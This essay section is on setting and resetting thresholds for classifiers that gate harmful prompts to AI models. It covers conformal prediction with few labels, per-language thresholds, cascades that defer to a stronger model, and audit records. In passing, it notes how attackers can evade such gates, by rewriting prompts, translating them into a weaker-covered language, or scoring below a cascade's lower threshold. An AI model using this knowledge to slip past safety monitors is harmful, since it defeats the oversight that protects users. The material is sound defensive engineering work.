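*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for operators who never find out whether the decisions they acted on were right. For each item, the system either makes a prediction or requests the true label, never both. A gate that sends some items to a human works much the same way.

The method chooses among a fixed list of candidate thresholds. A threshold m means that the prediction set includes every label whose probability is within m of the most likely one, so a larger m gives larger sets. The method then works as follows:

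1. With a small fixed probability ε, the system asks for the label and makes no prediction.
2. It uses the label to work out how each candidate would have done. A candidate earns nothing if its set would have left out the true label. Otherwise it earns 1 − m(1 − β), which favours small sets. A setting β, chosen by the operator, controls how strongly.
3. It divides each candidate's shortfall from the maximum reward by ε, so that the few labelled items stand in for all the others. The estimator for uneven audits uses the same idea.
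4. For items without a query, it picks a threshold at random, with much higher odds for candidates that have earned more.

Skalse and colleagues tested this on safety prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset. Using only plainly worded prompts, they trained a small classifier to sort prompts into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. Its accuracy was 0.79 on plainly worded prompts and 0.59 on prompts rewritten to evade a safeguard.

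On 6,404 of the rewritten prompts, the method queried about 5% of the labels, or roughly 345. With β at 0.75 and eight candidate thresholds, the prediction set contained the true label 77.6% of the time but averaged 5.75 labels. With 64 candidates, the average size fell to 2.99 and coverage to 72.1%. These coverage figures count every query as a failure. The proven minimum for expected coverage is much lower, at about 48% with 64 candidates. Adaptive conformal inference, which received every label, gave smaller sets for the same coverage, but the difference was modest considering how many more labels it used.

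The result is encouraging about labelling costs, but it is weak evidence about a gate where harm is rare. A set of three labels out of 14 might contain both "safe" and two kinds of risk, and the operator would still have to decide what to do with the prompt. The test also ran plain and rewritten prompts as separate streams, so it didn't measure how quickly the method adapts when prompts switch from one kind to the other. The guarantee assumes that nobody chooses later prompts in response to the system's earlier decisions, but a persistent attacker does.

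At the recommended query rate, a stream of a million items would need about 10,000 labels. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, only about ten of the labeled items would be harmful.

### Separate thresholds for separate groups

One threshold can give very different false positive rates for different languages, groups of users or input lengths. Setting a separate threshold for each group corrects this, but every group then needs its own control set. Ten languages and three length ranges make 30 groups. Showing that the false positive rate in each is at most 1%, with 95% confidence per group, takes at least 299 harmless examples per group, or 8,970 in total.

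With only 100 harmless examples per group, the operator would set each threshold at the group's highest score. Each group's true false positive rate would then have a 90% range of 0.05% to 3%, and about 11 of the 30 groups would exceed 1% by chance. It is hard even for a large company to collect enough examples for some groups. Kramár and colleagues tested their Gemini probes on 812 harmless long prompts, so even if all of them were used to set a 1% threshold for long inputs, it would depend on the eight highest scores.

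An operator can set a small group's threshold more precisely by assuming that its scores have the same distribution as everyone else's except for a different average. All 100 examples then help to set the threshold, because each helps to estimate the average. Under the bell curves, this narrows the 90% range to between 0.6% and 1.5%. However, the estimate will be wrong if the group has an unusual number of very high scores, and 100 examples are too few to check that. I would use separate thresholds only for groups with plenty of traffic and a clear difference in scores, and leave the rest on a shared one.

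Groups with equal false positive rates can still have different recall. Suppose harmless French prompts score half a standard deviation higher than English ones, but harmful prompts score the same in both languages. To keep the false positive rates equal, the French threshold has to be 2.83, which gives French a recall of 57% instead of 75%, so attackers would do better in French. The fixed harmful test set therefore needs examples from every group that has its own threshold, especially groups that an attacker can move a prompt into by translating it or pasting in more text.

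### Two thresholds and a stronger classifier

A gate can use two thresholds instead of one. It allows items that score below the lower threshold, blocks items that score above the upper one, and defers the rest to a slower, more accurate classifier or to a person.

Kramár and colleagues built such a cascade from their rolling-window probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash. To choose the thresholds, they started by sending every item to Flash, then moved items back to the probe from both ends of its score range. At each step, they chose the move that added the least error per Flash call avoided. Some moves reduced the error because the probe was right about items that Flash got wrong. Flash missed 21% of the attacks rewritten as stories, compared with 42% for the probe, but it flagged 14% of the harmless security questions, compared with 7% for the probe.

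The weighted error was 2.04% for Flash alone and 2.64% for the probe alone, and deferring 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. If all prompts cost the same, deferring 8% of them would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on every prompt, so the one-fiftieth figure may describe a different pair of thresholds.

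The evidence that the cascade is more accurate is weak, because the error bars are wide and overlap for most of the settings that Kramár and colleagues compared. They also swept the thresholds on the test data, which makes the best setting look slightly better than it would on new data. The cost saving is much more convincing and fits other results. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* reports that a similar cascade of a small and a larger guard model came within one percentage point of the larger model's accuracy at 55% lower cost.

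Deferral thresholds can also drift. *UniGuard* (2026) describes two versions of a small guard model, each with a confidence threshold that let it decide at least 80% of the development examples without review. On new test sets, the version trained to have well-calibrated confidence decided about three-quarters of the items. The other decided only about two-fifths, so it would have sent roughly 60% for review.

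An increase in deferrals is easy to notice. An attack that scores below the lower threshold is more dangerous because it never reaches the stronger classifier. A cascade built on the ordinary attention probe, which missed most long attacks, would probably have let them through without running Flash. The operator can check for such misses with little extra compute by sending the stronger classifier a small random sample of inputs that score below the lower threshold.

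### When to reset and what to record

Every model update requires a threshold check before release. The operator scores the control set and the harmful test set with the new version, sets a new threshold, and launches the version and threshold together. Waiting for an alarm would leave the gate at the wrong threshold until enough traffic had arrived to trigger the alarm.

After a drift alarm, the operator should reset only if the cause turns out to be shifted scores or new harmless traffic.

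Scheduled checks catch slow changes that trigger no alarm, but a check shouldn't lead automatically to a reset. Because of sampling error, monthly resets would change the true false positive rate even if the traffic stayed the same. It is better to keep the old threshold unless the false positive rate on the new data differs from the target by more than chance would explain.

For each reset, the operator should record:

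- the old and new thresholds, the target rate and the reason for the change
- the versions of the detector, the model and the written rules on what counts as harmful
- where the control examples came from, who or what labelled them, and how many scored above the new threshold
- the false positive rate and recall at both thresholds, with recall measured on the fixed harmful set
- who approved the change and how to reverse it

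Also keeping the individual scores lets someone recompute all of this later. Without a record, a reviewer who sees flags halve in March can't tell whether there were fewer attacks or a colleague raised the threshold.

### When no threshold is good enough

Sometimes an operator has a limit for false positives and another for misses, and no threshold meets both. Suppose the limits are 1% and 10%. In the bell-curve example, keeping false positives to 1% requires a threshold at least 2.33 above the harmless mean, and keeping misses to 10% requires one at least 1.28 below the harmful mean. To meet both limits, the means would have to be at least 3.61 apart, but they are 3 apart. If the threshold is set for 1% false positives, the gate misses 25% of harmful items, and if it is set to miss 10% of harmful items, the gate flags 4.3% of harmless ones.

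This is worth checking before collecting a large control set. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026), which studies when a simple model can safely replace an expensive one, recommends the same order of work. It finds that how many items the simple model can handle depends mainly on how well the routing classifier ranks them, and less on how well it is calibrated. The safety gate here would need an AUROC of about 0.995, up from 0.983, to meet both limits. The operator has to improve the detector, add a second one that catches different things, or restrict the service, for example by withholding a capability or delaying a release.

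Anthropic took the last of these options in 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Johnson treats the pause as part of the six-week delay, but Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the delay applies to training the next model and didn't follow a specific incident.

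A more capable model can make an existing gate inadequate even if no score changes, because each miss may do more damage. If a miss did ten times as much damage in the bell-curve example, the best threshold would fall from 2.33 to 1.56. The gate would then catch 93% of harmful items but flag 6% of harmless ones, more than many users would tolerate. Amodei's statement about the classifiers gives no error rates, so we can't tell whether they missed too many harmful requests or could avoid misses only by blocking too many harmless ones.
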